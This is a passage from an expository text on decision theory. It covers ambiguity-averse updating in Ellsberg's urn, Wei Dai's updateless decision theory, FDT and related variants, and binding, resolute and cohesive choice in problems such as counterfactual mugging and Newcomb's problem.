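Machina's approach works less well for the urn. In "Dynamically Consistent Beliefs Must Be Bayesian" (1993), as Hanany and Klibanoff summarize it, Epstein and Le Breton required the later self to rank all her options by fitting them into the original plan. They also required her preferences, before and after the news, to satisfy Savage's axioms other than the sure-thing principle. They proved that she must then act as if each event had a single probability. This rules out Ellsberg's preferences, but not every unusual attitude to known risks, because she need not maximize expected utility.

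Hanany and Klibanoff avoid this result by requiring only that the plan she chose still look at least as good as any available alternative that would have had the same results in the branches now ruled out. Her ranking of the options she rejected may change. Under this weaker condition, she can keep her worst-case rule if, on hearing the news, she updates some of her priors and discards the others.

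In the version where yellow wins, she can keep only the priors that make black at least as probable as red. After she learns "not yellow", these priors give black a probability between 1/2 and 2/3, and red a probability between 1/3 and 1/2. Her lowest probability of winning is then 1/2 if she bets on black and 1/3 if she bets on red, so she bets on black as planned. In the version where yellow loses, she keeps the priors that make red at least as probable as black, and bets on red.

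The options she turns down can matter too. Following a variation of theirs, suppose that after "not yellow" she can also take a sure payment of 0.6. This doesn't change the best plan in either variant. But for that plan to remain best after the news, every prior she keeps must give black a probability of at least 0.6 in the variant where yellow wins, and red at least 0.6 in the variant where yellow loses, and no prior does both. Hanany and Klibanoff prove that for agents with the worst-case rule, any consistent way of updating must depend on the available options as well as the news and the chosen plan. An expected utility maximizer doesn't have this problem, and Bayes' rule is the only consistent way for her to update.

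In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009), Al-Najjar and Weinstein find such updating hard to defend as rational. In one of their examples, the agent can buy a bet before the draw that pays $10 if the ball is yellow. She buys it at $3 but not at $4. On learning that the ball isn't yellow, she therefore bets on black if the price was $3 and on red if it was $4, even though she has the same information about the urn in both cases. They compare this to letting sunk costs influence a decision. Strictly, her bet depends on whether yellow would have won her the prize, not on the price, but yellow can no longer win in either case.

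They also object that the procedure is circular. An agent is supposed to use her updated beliefs to decide what to do, but here she has to know what she planned to do before she can work out what to believe. The rule adds nothing to the advice to make the best plan and keep to it. Hanany and Klibanoff come close to granting this when they say that, psychologically, dynamic consistency can be seen as "a rationalization property". Their results show that an ambiguity-averse agent can have beliefs that support her plan, but don't give her evidence for those beliefs.

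Epstein and Schneider (2003) instead restrict the set of priors from the start. If the agent combines the probability of "not yellow" from one admissible prior with the probability of red given "not yellow" from another, the result must also be an admissible prior. The priors for the urn don't meet this condition. The prior with no black balls gives "not yellow" a probability of 1/3, and the prior with no yellow balls gives red a probability of 1/3 given "not yellow". Combining them gives red a probability of 1/9, but she knows that it is 1/3. If she added all the missing combinations, her probability of red would range from 1/9 to 1. Her earlier self would then also plan to bet on red, but only by disregarding the one proportion she had been told.

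Al-Najjar and Weinstein think ambiguity aversion is a mistake, and they find the behavior it leads to, including the refusal of free information, absurd. In their account, people sensibly avoid bets with unknown odds in ordinary life, because whoever offers the bet may have rigged it, and they carry the habit over to an urn that nobody can manipulate. Siniscalchi replies in *Two out of three ain't bad* that the behavior reflects trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity.

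### How close this comes to updateless choice

An updateless agent with the same worst-case rule would also bet on black when there is a prize on yellow. Like Hanany and Klibanoff's agent, she carries out the policy that looked best beforehand and lets the prize on yellow affect her bet even after she knows the ball isn't yellow.

The updateless agent doesn't have to change her beliefs to follow the plan. She compares the ex ante values, 2/3 and 1/3, and can bet on black while still thinking its probability might be zero. Hanany and Klibanoff's agent chooses by ex post value and discards priors until that value favors the plan.

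This method can't make her pay Omega in counterfactual mugging. Once she updates on tails, paying costs her $100 under every prior, so discarding priors won't help. Hanany and Klibanoff's condition doesn't require her to pay either, because it compares the plan only with alternatives that have the same results in the other branch, and refusing on tails changes the result on heads from $10,000 to nothing. By their definition, an agent who plans to pay and then refuses is not dynamically inconsistent.

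Wakker's own proposal, which he calls strategic updating, is much closer to UDT. After observation o, the later self values each action a at

V_o(a) = max of V(π) over all policies π with π(o) = a.

This is the ex ante value of the best complete policy that includes the action. Wakker proved that an agent who chooses by this value always follows the best initial plan. He considered only ordinary chance events, but if V(π) also included the effects of a predictor's response to π, an agent using the same formula would pay Omega.

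He contrasts this with committed updating, his name for the usual method of holding the other branch fixed at what the agent had planned. Both methods endorse the original plan, but they can rank the remaining options differently. After heads, the gambler's first choice is the $112 gamble. To find her second choice, committed updating assumes she would have taken the $100 gamble on tails, which puts the $100 gamble ahead of the certain $40, by 24.2 to 23.9. Strategic updating lets her reconsider tails as well, which puts the $40 ahead, because the plan of taking $40 on both heads and tails is worth 25.7. She would have chosen that plan if the $112 gamble had never been available. Wakker accepts that committed updating is reasonable if she learns only after the toss that the $112 gamble is unavailable, since she really would have gambled on tails.

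Wakker expects some readers to complain that such an agent defends her choice with "vacuous promises" about what she would have done in an event she knows did not occur. The complaint is stronger against the gambler and Ellsberg's bettor than against someone who pays Omega, because Omega rewards the policy of paying, while nobody rewards the bettor for planning to bet on black. Her plan is better than betting on red if the urn has more than 30 black balls and worse if it has fewer, and she prefers it beforehand only because she judges plans by their worst case. She could end the disagreement by adopting a single prior and maximizing expected utility, but an agent who already does both can still disagree with her earlier self about paying Omega.

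## How updateless decision theory chooses

An agent who pays Omega after losing the coin toss needs a way of choosing that still counts the branch where she won. Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009) describes one as an algorithm for an AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky had not yet published his timeless decision theory, so Dai wanted to combine ideas from the forum's discussions into an alternative. Treating the agent as a program lets him specify exactly where in the world its decision makes a difference.

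### A decision as the output of a program

Dai asks the reader to imagine being the AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It has to return another string, Y, as its decision. It can't choose Y by running S to see what it outputs, because the question is what S should be.

Dai first considers the "logical consequences" of S returning Y on input X. Every program that calls S with that input will receive Y and continue from there. A program may instead contain a different subroutine, S′, that always gives the same answers as S. Choosing an output for S then also determines what S′ returns, although neither subroutine affects the other. Logical consequences also include looser connections, such as an S′ that matches S only on some inputs.

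He then treats the physical universe as a program that runs S somewhere inside it. An agent that is unsure which universe it lives in has a list of such programs, P₁, P₂, P₃ and so on. Each has an execution history, a complete record of what happens when it runs. The agent's utility function U assigns a value to every combination E of histories, one for each program. If what the agent wants from one program doesn't depend on what happens in the others, its preferences reduce to a prior over the programs and a utility for each program's history. Dai doesn't say what the prior should be, though he suggests that a general theory should by default cover every mathematical structure, since they might all exist.

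The last component is a subroutine that Dai calls the "mathematical intuition". For each possible output Y, it estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on input X, and expresses the answer as a probability distribution P_Y over the combinations of histories. The algorithm returns the output with the highest value of

Σ P_Y(E) · U(E),

where the sum runs over all the combinations. The subroutine has to work with probabilities because an agent usually can't trace every consequence of its output through a complicated program. Dai doesn't explain how it would do this, and calls uncertainty about mathematics an open problem.

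### Counterfactual mugging as a program

Dai's program for counterfactual mugging swaps the two sides of the coin, so that Omega asks for money on heads. The agent starts with $100. If the coin lands heads, the program runs S on the input "heads" and subtracts $100 if S returns "give $100". If it lands tails, the program doesn't run S directly. It runs Omega's prediction of what S would return on "heads", and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "give $100". With a perfect predictor, the agent ends up with one of these balances:

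| Coin | What the program runs | If S gives on "heads" | If S refuses on "heads" |
|---|---|---|---|
| heads | S, on the input "heads" | $0 | $100 |
| tails | Omega's prediction of S on "heads" | $10,100 | $100 |

Suppose the algorithm receives the input "heads". It looks for every place where its output on that input affects the outcome, and finds one in each row. Giving is worth 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050, and refusing is worth $100, so it gives. The difference is $4,950, the same as when we compared the policies directly. As before, Omega's predictions don't have to be perfect.

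Dai's algorithm keeps both rows, each with its original weight of one half, even when the agent sees "heads". An updateful agent would set the probability of tails to zero, ignore the second row, and compare $0 with $100.

Paying also depends on how the mathematical intuition subroutine treats Omega's prediction. A follower of CDT could accept this framework but insist that the model of S Omega had already consulted would have given the same answer even if S had returned something else. With that assumption built into the subroutine, the algorithm does not pay. To justify paying, the agent must therefore keep both rows and also accept that the prediction varies with its output.

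### What the agent does with an observation

Some programs on the agent's list may never run S on the input the agent has received, and may contain nothing else that depends on S's output for that input. These programs add the same amount to the total for every option, so, as Dai points out, the algorithm can ignore them without setting their probabilities to zero and rescaling the others.

The walker with the umbrella shows why this gives the same choices as updating. If the forecast is for rain, taking the umbrella contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3 to her ex ante total, and leaving it contributes 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Her plan for a dry forecast adds 3.4 in either case. Subtracting the 3.4 from each total and dividing by 0.6 gives the ex post values, 5 and 1. Subtracting a constant and dividing by a positive number can't change which option is best.

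Dai's second example uses an urn with five red balls and five white balls. The program draws them one at a time without replacement. Before each draw, it runs S on the list of colors so far, and S returns a probability that the next ball is red. If the ball is red, the agent's score changes by the base-2 logarithm of that probability, and if it is white, by the base-2 logarithm of one minus that probability. These logarithms are never positive, so the best possible score is zero. The agent wants the highest average score over all 3,628,800 possible orders of the ten balls.

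The best first prediction is 5/10. S's prediction after one red ball affects the score only in the 1,814,400 orders that begin with red. The second ball is red in 806,400 of these and white in 1,008,000, so the prediction with the highest average score is the proportion of reds, 4/9, which is also the probability an agent would reach by updating. After a second red ball, the best prediction is 3/8. S can find these numbers without applying Bayes' rule, by working out which function from histories to predictions has the highest average score.

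An agent that really ignored evidence would predict 0.5 before every draw and always end with a score of −10. The best policy scores about −7.98, the base-2 logarithm of 1/252, whatever the order, because its successive predictions in effect give each of the 252 equally likely color sequences a probability of 1/252.

Like the updateless walker, Dai's agent uses what it sees. X contains everything the agent has observed, and a different X can lead to a different output. *UDT1.01* (2024), the first post in a series on turning UDT into a workable algorithm, says "Observations are for locating yourself". The agent uses them to determine which of its policy's instructions to follow. Some good policies, such as Alice's policy of never showing her card, prescribe the same action for every observation, but they are better than the alternatives because of how others would respond to those alternatives.

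The agent that pays Omega has no doubt about how the coin landed. Suppose that after Omega shows it heads, someone offers it a bet that pays $1 on heads, and that Omega ignores its answer. The agent should buy the bet for 99 cents, because it buys it only in runs where the coin has landed heads. It therefore bets as an updateful agent would, but still hands over the $100.

### Choosing the whole mapping

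Dai's first algorithm, now known as UDT1, picks an output only for the input it has received. He had assumed that good policies would emerge from these separate choices, but then found a case where they don't. Omega copies an agent and gives one copy the number 1 and the other the number 2. Each copy sees its own number and has to choose A or B without communicating. If they choose differently, each gets $10. Otherwise neither gets anything.

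Copy 1 has to estimate what copy 2 will do if copy 1 chooses A. If it concludes that copy 2 will also choose A, it should conclude that copy 2 will choose B if copy 1 does, because the two letters play the same role in the problem. Both options then seem worthless. If it instead expects copy 2 to make the opposite choice, A and B are both worth $10. Either way the options are tied, and copy 1 might break the tie by taking the letter that comes first in the alphabet. Copy 2 reasons the same way and also picks A, so they get nothing.

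One could rescue UDT1 by giving it a mathematical intuition subroutine that predicts copy 1 will choose A and copy 2 will choose B, whatever the other does. Each copy would then choose as the other expects, and both would get $10. But whoever wrote that subroutine would already have solved the problem, and UDT1 would only be following their solution.

Dai's repair, UDT1.1, sets the input aside at first and compares complete mappings from inputs to outputs. The numbered copies have four of them:

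| Copy 1 | Copy 2 | Payment to each |
|---|---|---|
| A | A | $0 |
| B | B | $0 |
| A | B | $10 |
| B | A | $10 |

The last two mappings still tie, but the tie is now harmless because both copies run the same calculation and break it the same way, say in favor of the third mapping. Each copy then looks up its own number in that mapping, and the two choose differently.

UDT1 can also go wrong without a tie. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* gives an example in which someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers it either $10 or $20. The agent gets nothing if a simulation shows that it would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. Suppose a UDT1 agent treats its two possible responses as independent and is 90% confident that it would have taken the $10 on the other side. Taking $10 is then worth $9 and taking $20 is worth $2, so it takes the $10. It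 would reason the same way on the other side, so its expectation is correct and it never discovers that it could have had $20. UDT1.1 compares the mappings and takes $20 on both sides.

In game theory this is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player can do better by changing only their own. Here the players are the same agent in two different branches. *UDT1.01* points out that such games can have equilibria that are worse for everyone than another outcome, even though the players share one utility function. An agent using Wakker's strategic updating, which values an action by the best complete policy that includes it, would also take the $20. This method wouldn't help the numbered copies, though, because A and B each belong to a policy worth $10.

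McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states both versions formally. In UDT1, the mathematical intuition is a function M(X, Y, E), which gives the probability that the programs will have the histories E if the algorithm returns Y on input X. In UDT1.1 a mapping f replaces the input and output, and the expected utility of the mapping is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) · U(E),

where the sum again runs over all the combinations of histories. The algorithm finds the mapping f* with the highest expected utility and, on receiving X, returns f*(X). The input plays no part in the first step. As McAllister notes, an algorithm that remembers f* never has to calculate another expected utility.

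A mapping is the same thing as a policy, and EU(f) is its ex ante value. If we group the histories by what the agent observes, we get the earlier formula V(π) = Σ P(o | π) · v(o, π). M gives both the probability of each observation and the probabilities of what follows it.

The number of policies grows extremely fast with the number of steps. An agent that makes one of two observations and takes one of two actions at each of ten steps can face over a thousand situations, and it has more than 10³⁰⁰ policies to compare. *UDT1.01* shows that searching them all takes time doubly exponential in the number of steps. There is no general shortcut, because for any policy there is a possible world that rewards exactly that policy and punishes all the others. A practical version would have to assume something about the kind of world it is in.

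### Two choices in one formula

McAllister's M(f, E) combines two decisions about how to evaluate a policy. The first is when to evaluate it. M doesn't depend on X, so the agent compares policies from the standpoint it had before its observation. The second is what to treat as varying with the policy, which may include a prediction that Omega has already made. An agent that evaluates policies without updating on its observation can still use causal, evidential or functional dependence to settle the second.

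*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, by Matt MacDermott, Tom Everitt and Francesco Belardinelli, uses diagrams to distinguish these choices. An ordinary causal graph has a node for each variable and arrows from causes to effects. A mechanised graph adds a second node for each variable, its mechanism, which determines how the variable responds to its causes. The mechanism behind an agent's action is her policy. In Newcomb's problem, arrows run from her policy to her action and to the predictor's mechanism, which leads to the prediction. The action and the prediction both have arrows to the payoff. Transparent Newcomb adds an arrow from the prediction to the action, since the agent sees the result of the prediction before she acts.

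An evidential calculation conditions on a node's value, revising the probability of anything correlated with it, including its causes. A causal calculation intervenes on the node, an operation written do(·). It sets the node's value from outside and removes the arrows that lead into it, so only the node's effects change. A functional calculation also intervenes, but in a graph whose arrows can represent logical dependence as well as physical causation. For example, an arrow can run from the output of one piece of code to the output of an identical copy elsewhere.

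This gives six theories, where a is an action, o is the observation and π is a policy. The last column concerns a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and a twin with the same source code. Each does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect.

| Theory | What it maximizes | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb, second box full | Twin dilemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
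| EDT | E[U ∣ a, o] | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | E[U ∣ do(a), o] | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| Updateful FDT | E[U ∣ do(a), o], logical graph | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | E[U ∣ π] | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | E[U ∣ do(π)] | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | E[U ∣ do(π)], logical graph | one box | one box | cooperate |

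In Transparent Newcomb, the theories' recommendations depend on when the agent evaluates her options. In the top three rows, she conditions on seeing the second box full, so she takes both boxes for the extra $1,000. In the bottom three rows, she treats the prediction as uncertain, so changing her policy changes how likely the box is to be full, whichever kind of dependence she uses.

The theories give different answers in the twin dilemma because they treat the dependence between the two players' policies differently. The players observe nothing before they choose, so being updateless has no effect. Followers of EDT cooperate because cooperating is good evidence that the twin will too. An updateless follower of CDT still defects, because she imagines changing the policy produced by her own copy of the code while her twin's stays the same, and defecting then gives her a better outcome whatever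 the twin does. FDT treats the twin's policy as depending on the agent's, so followers of FDT cooperate.

The graphs also show when the updateless theories agree. Conditioning on a node with no arrows leading into it gives the same result as intervening on it. The agent's policy is such a node in both of Newcomb's problems, so updateless EDT and updateless CDT make the same calculation. In the twin dilemma, the shared source code comes before both players' policies and correlates them. Conditioning on one player's policy takes this correlation into account, while a physical intervention on it removes the correlation.

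The order of events still matters for updateless CDT. According to LessWrong, a follower of CDT won't agree to pay if Omega has already made its copy of her, even while the coin is covered. She has no observation to disregard, so disregarding observations doesn't change her choice. An updateless follower of CDT pays Omega only if the policy she imagines changing existed before Omega made the copy.

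The termite letter is a case where either becoming updateless or switching from EDT to CDT corrects the same mistake. A follower of EDT pays after reading the letter. Under updateless EDT she would keep the money, because refusing has the lower expected cost under her prior. A follower of CDT also keeps it, even though she updates on the letter.

Letting the prediction depend on the policy also removes a difficulty in transparent Newcomb. Suppose the predictor filled the second box exactly when it forecast that the agent would take one box. An agent who takes one box only if the second is empty would then prove every forecast wrong. Some philosophers forbid such policies to avoid this problem. MacDermott and colleagues instead have the predictor forecast how the agent would respond to a full box. Every policy, including the one above, specifies that response.

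The theories also require different kinds of knowledge. One can learn what EDT requires by watching similar agents and recording what they observe, do and receive. For CDT, one could in principle assign actions to similar agents at random, provided that the predictor can't foresee the assignments. For updateless CDT, one could assign whole policies instead. MacDermott and colleagues know of no experiment that would reveal the logical arrows FDT needs. They think updateless EDT is probably an adequate substitute for FDT, because it needs only correlations and the two seem to disagree only in cases that philosophers doubt are well defined.

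### Why Dai does not endorse FDT

Yudkowsky and Soares define FDT with an equation that is closer to UDT1 than to UDT1.1. The agent's model of the world includes a variable for what her decision algorithm returns on her current input. She imagines setting that variable to each possible output and picks the output with the best expected result. If she observes y rather than x, she intervenes on a different variable, the algorithm's output on y, instead of conditioning on y. This is another way an observation can guide an agent without ruling out other branches. In a footnote, they say they prefer a version that compares whole policies, though the difference matters only in some problems with several agents.

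FDT and UDT are closely related, and Dai doesn't mind people calling FDT a version of UDT, but he disagrees with how FDT works out what would follow from a different output. Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute quotes Soares's recollection of the disagreement in *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory* (2021), a conversation that Bensinger published. As Soares recalls it, FDT relies on "causal-graph-style counterpossible reasoning", while Dai hopes that evidential conditioning will be enough. Soares says this was one reason Dai declined to co-author the FDT paper.

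Counterpossible reasoning is reasoning about what would be true if something impossible were the case. An algorithm that returns "refuse" on a given input does so by mathematical necessity, just as 6288 + 1048 is 7336. To consider paying, an agent who follows FDT has to imagine the same algorithm returning "pay" on that input. She uses a graph to decide which other facts would change with it, including Omega's prediction.

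In Dai's alternative, the agent doesn't yet know what her algorithm will return, so she can give each possible output a probability, as she might to an unproved conjecture. She can then ask what she should expect about Omega given that the output is "pay". She needs no separate graph of logical dependencies, because her probabilities already connect her output to Omega's prediction.

Neither method was complete when Yudkowsky and Soares wrote. They considered an evidential version of FDT but had no definition of probabilities conditional on a false mathematical statement. The agent needs such a probability for every output except the one she will actually produce. Their own version avoids this problem by assuming that someone has supplied the graph. They say that how to construct such a graph is perhaps the largest open problem for FDT.

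The disagreement could affect what an agent does in the smoking lesion problem. An inherited lesion makes people enjoy smoking and gives them cancer, but smoking itself is harmless. An agent who would enjoy a cigarette should apparently have one, as CDT and FDT recommend. A simple version of EDT recommends abstaining, because smoking is evidence that she has the lesion. Dai intended UDT to be evidential, but MacDermott and colleagues think it seems to disagree with updateless EDT here. They prefer to group it with FDT, while LessWrong groups it with the evidential theories.

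It isn't clear that the case separates the theories. If the agent already knows how much she wants to smoke, smoking may give her no further evidence about the lesion, and EDT would allow it. Abram Demski, a researcher at the same institute, said in the exchange that EDT and CDT choose the same action in this problem. His colleague Scott Garrabrant thought that making their updateless versions differ would require giving the agent some odd, non-Bayesian way of forming beliefs, though he added that all real agents have one.

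The name FDT has caused some confusion. Demski used it for a broad framework that might or might not be updateless, and said its updateful form is basically Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory, which tells an agent not to pay in counterfactual mugging. Bensinger thought the FDT paper was meant to commit FDT to updatelessness but leave open the choice between conditioning and intervening. On his reading, Dai's theory would count as one kind of FDT, even though Dai rejects the version the paper presents.

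*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* (2026) proposes to separate the two choices completely. It would leave the dispute between EDT and CDT to decision theory and move updatelessness to a new subject called commitment theory, which would study how an agent can cooperate with her past self. People who find it absurd that the later self should pay could then still agree that committing beforehand would have been wise. In a comment on the post, Dai resisted the division. He didn't want to concede that agents should force their future selves to be irrational until the simpler view, that they should just do what is rational at all times, had been ruled out.

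## Forecasting, binding and resolve as other ways to handle the conflict

An agent who follows CDT or EDT can foresee the conflict and try to manage it without adopting UDT. If she hears about counterfactual mugging before the coin toss, she knows that a policy of paying is worth $4,950 to her, but also that she will want to refuse if the coin lands tails. Hey and Lotito (2018), in *Naive, resolute or sophisticated?*, list three responses that economists have identified in dynamically inconsistent people. A naive decision maker ignores the inconsistency, a sophisticated one takes it into account, and a resolute one doesn't let it affect what she does.

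### Three agents play Omega's game

Suppose Omega predicts perfectly and explains the game before tossing the coin or making its prediction. The naive agent compares the two policies and plans to pay, without asking whether she will go through with it. When the coin lands tails, she updates and keeps her $100. Omega foresaw this, so she would have received nothing if the coin had landed heads.

Her mistake about her own behavior can cost her money. If Omega charged $1,000 to play, she would accept, because she expects the game to be worth $4,950. She would then end up $1,000 poorer however the coin landed. She would also turn down a contract that forced her to pay on tails, even if it cost only $1, because she thinks she will pay without one.

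The sophisticated agent does what Strotz recommended and treats her later choices as facts to plan around. She reasons backward from the last decision, sees that she would refuse after tails, and concludes that the game as it stands is worth nothing, so she won't pay to enter it. She will, however, pay to change her later self's incentives. For example, she might deposit $200 with a friend who will return the money unless she refuses Omega. Refusing would then cost her $200 and paying would cost $100, so her later self pays, even though she still chooses by ex post value.

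The deposit is a form of binding, an act by the earlier self that forces or pays the later self to follow a plan. If the friend charges a fee of c dollars whichever way the coin lands, the arrangement has an expected value of 4,950 − c dollars, so the agent should accept any fee below $4,950. If Omega is right only 90% of the time, paying has a smaller advantage over refusing, so the limit falls to $3,950.

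Binding works only if the later self can't cheaply undo it. Yudkowsky's *Introduction to Logical Decision Theory for Analytic Philosophers* imagines a follower of CDT who expects to face Newcomb's problem. Before Omega arrives, she might pay an assistant $100, or even $100,000, to threaten to shoot her unless she leaves the $1,000 behind. If she later gets an unexpected chance to send the assistant away for $100, she takes it, even if she believes Omega foresaw this and left the other box empty. After tails, the agent with the deposit would similarly pay her friend anything up to $100 to cancel the contract. If the friend would accept, Omega can predict that too, and the contract is worthless from the start.

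The philosopher Edward McClennen defended resolute choice in a 1990 book. His resolute agent plans to pay, updates on tails like anyone else, and pays because that was her plan. She doesn't need a contract, so she keeps the full $4,950.

It is less clear what she wants when she hands over the money. Rabinowicz (1995) describes resolute choice as adjusting one's preferences afterward to fit the plan one has adopted. If she does this, she now prefers to pay, like the hitchhiker who cares about keeping promises. If her preferences stay the same, she pays even though she thinks refusing would leave her better off, which needs explaining. Bermúdez (2010) sees a clash between the perspective from which resolute choice is compelling and the one from which it has to guide action.

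### Extra options and extra willpower

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two abilities that people might mean by binding. An agent may have extra options, each of which leads directly to the outcome that some complete plan would have produced. Or she may have extra willpower, so that she carries out whatever she plans. Willpower doesn't help an agent who always follows standard decision theory, by which Meacham means CDT or EDT applied afresh at each choice. She would carry out a plan anyway if every step followed the theory, and she can't carry out any other plan while still always following the theory.

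In 2004, the philosophers Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne defended standard decision theory by considering what an agent could do with extra options, such as binding herself. In one of their cases, Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, the first half the apple, the next a quarter, and so on. He offers them all to Eve, one at a time, within two minutes. Each piece is worth its size to her, but she loses 10 units if she accepts infinitely many. Accepting any given piece makes her better off, whatever she does about the others. So she accepts them all and ends up with −9, when refusing them all would have left her with 0. If she could bind herself, she might take the first hundred pieces and then stop. Arntzenius and his colleagues conclude that her decision theory isn't at fault and that the case only shows how useful it can be to bind oneself.

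The same defense also applies to conflicts that, unlike Eve's, come from learning. Meacham discusses another of Arntzenius's examples, in which an agent bets on ten baseball games between the Yankees and the Red Sox. The Yankees have a 90% chance of winning each game. A bet on them wins $1 or loses $2, and a bet on the Red Sox wins $2 or loses $1. Before each bet, an infallible predictor tells the agent whether she will win it.

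A follower of EDT then always bets on the Red Sox, because a winning bet on them pays more and a losing bet costs less. She loses an average of 70 cents a game, whereas betting on the Yankees would gain her an average of 70 cents. Before she hears the predictor, she would therefore pay up to $1.40 a game to bind herself to betting on the Yankees. A follower of CDT bets on the Yankees anyway, because the prediction has no causal effect on the game.

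Binding can also help followers of CDT. In the Death in Damascus problem, a man must be in either Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and Death will be waiting in whichever city he was predicted to choose. As soon as he decides on one city, the other looks safer. In Reed Richter's version, the man starts halfway between the two. Each time he walks toward one city, he becomes more confident that Death is waiting there, and he turns back. He can foresee that he will waste four hours in the desert this way, which he could avoid by binding himself to either city.

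Meacham nevertheless rejects the defense, which he calls the Binding Principle. Giving someone a way to bind herself puts her in a different decision problem, and a theory that gives good advice there may still give bad advice in the original one. He points out that the man in the desert would also do better with a coin whose fall Death couldn't predict, which would give him an even chance of surviving, but this doesn't help him if he has no such coin. Meacham accepts that we shouldn't blame a theory for a bad result that every theory would produce unless the agent could bind herself. But this doesn't excuse CDT or EDT, because he can describe a rule that avoids their bad results without binding.

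### Doing what one would have bound oneself to do

Meacham calls this rule cohesive decision theory. It uses comprehensive strategies, which assign an act to every decision problem the agent could face. A decision problem consists of her probabilities, her utilities and the acts available to her at that moment. The value of a strategy S is

CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

where the sum runs over all the possible worlds w. Her initial utility for a world is iu(w), and ic(w : S) is the probability that her initial beliefs give to that world on the supposition that she acts in accordance with S. One can read the supposition evidentially or causally, which gives two versions of the theory. The agent finds the strategy with the highest value and performs the act it assigns to her present problem. In other words, she does what she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to.

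After tails, a cohesive agent pays Omega because she finds that paying is part of the best strategy. Meacham stresses that she doesn't need willpower, foresight or an earlier plan, and he contrasts his theory on this point with McClennen's and with similar proposals by the philosophers Michael Bratman and David Gauthier. If Omega first mentions the game after the toss, a resolute agent refuses because she has no plan to keep. A cohesive agent still pays, provided that her initial probabilities didn't favor predictors like No-mega, who reward refusal.

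Meacham points out that an agent who follows cohesive decision theory still uses what she learns, because her current probabilities are part of the decision problem. The theory therefore works much like UDT1.1. Unlike Dai, Meacham doesn't treat the agent as a program or discuss logical dependence between her choice and a prediction.

He does discuss which beliefs should count as initial. Using the first probabilities the agent ever had seems arbitrary to him. He finds it more attractive to use her "ur-priors", the probabilities she ought to have if she had no evidence at all. Another possibility is to use the initial probabilities of an ideal person in her situation. She may also be unsure what her initial probabilities were, and may no longer have her initial utilities. For such an agent, Meacham offers a second formula,

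CoEU₂(S) = Σ cr(ic) · Σ ic(w : S) · u(w),

where cr(ic) is her present probability that ic describes her initial beliefs, and u is her present utility function. The outer sum runs over all the initial beliefs she might have had, so she averages over them.

Cohesive decision theory also has a drawback that the sophisticated agent avoids. Meacham describes an alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar but expects to start drinking if she goes. Her best strategy is to go and not drink, so cohesive decision theory recommends going. A sophisticated agent would predict the lapse and stay at home. Omega's entry fee creates the same danger for someone who tries to follow cohesive decision theory but might refuse to pay after tails. The theory recommends paying the $1,000 fee because the best strategy is to enter and then pay on tails, but she may pay the fee and then fail to follow the rest of the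 strategy.

### Son of CDT and Son of EDT

A program that can rewrite its own code doesn't need a separate contract for every game. It can commit once to the policy that its current theory favors for all its future decisions. The procedure that a follower of CDT would adopt in this way is called "Son of CDT", and the equivalent for EDT is "Son of EDT". A sophisticated agent that follows either theory would choose the corresponding procedure if it could bind itself completely and lose nothing by doing so.

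In an example from *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, what CDT recommends depends on when a program can rewrite itself. The program will soon play a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself. Each player gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Before the copying, the program can cause both players to cooperate by rewriting itself, which raises its payoff from 1 to 2. After the copying, rewriting itself changes only one player. If the other cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1, so the program leaves its code alone and defects. Its preferences don't change, but its choice has fewer effects after the copying.

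Yudkowsky gives an example of the same pattern. Suppose a CDT agent gains the ability to rewrite itself at 7 a.m. and will face Newcomb's problem at 9. If Omega scans it at 8, the agent rewrites itself to take one box, because the change can affect Omega's prediction. If Omega scanned it at 6, the change comes too late, so the agent rewrites itself to take both boxes. Omega's prediction may be equally accurate in both cases, because anyone who understands the 6 a.m. program well enough can work out how it will rewrite itself at 7. According to Yudkowsky, Son of CDT probably follows a logical theory like FDT for correlations that form after 7 a.m. and CDT for those that formed earlier.

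The same thing happens in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega has already scanned the agent at 6 a.m., and let q be the agent's probability at 7 that Omega has predicted payment. By CDT, the two possible commitments are worth:

- committing to pay: 0.5 × q × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $5,000q − $50
- committing to refuse: 0.5 × q × $10,000 = $5,000q

Committing to refuse is better than committing to pay by $50, whatever q is. Omega foresees the refusal, so Son of CDT gets nothing on heads. For UDT, q is 1 if it pays and 0 if it refuses, so paying is better by $4,950.

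*Toward Idealized Decision Theory* uses a variant of counterfactual blackmail, called retro blackmail, to show how others might exploit this. The blackmailer, this time a researcher with a copy of an AI's original code, again releases a virus only if confident of being paid. The virus would cost the researcher and the AI $150 million each, and the researcher would demand $100 million. Before the researcher decides, the AI can rewrite itself so that it would refuse to pay.

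Under CDT, the AI shouldn't rewrite itself, because doing so now has no effect on what the researcher finds in the original code. If the AI is certain that the attack will come anyway, it would pay $49 million to avoid the change, since giving in will save it $50 million. Becoming updateless doesn't solve this problem unless the AI also treats what the researcher finds in the copy as depending on its own choice.

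EDT doesn't depend on the time of the scan in this way. At 7 a.m., committing to pay is excellent evidence that the 6 a.m. scan revealed an agent who would pay, so Son of EDT values the commitment at $4,950 and makes it. But it still takes into account what it knows by then. If it learned at 6:30 that the coin had landed tails, it values a commitment to pay at −$100 and refuses. UDT pays even then, as long as its prior gives heads and tails equal probability.

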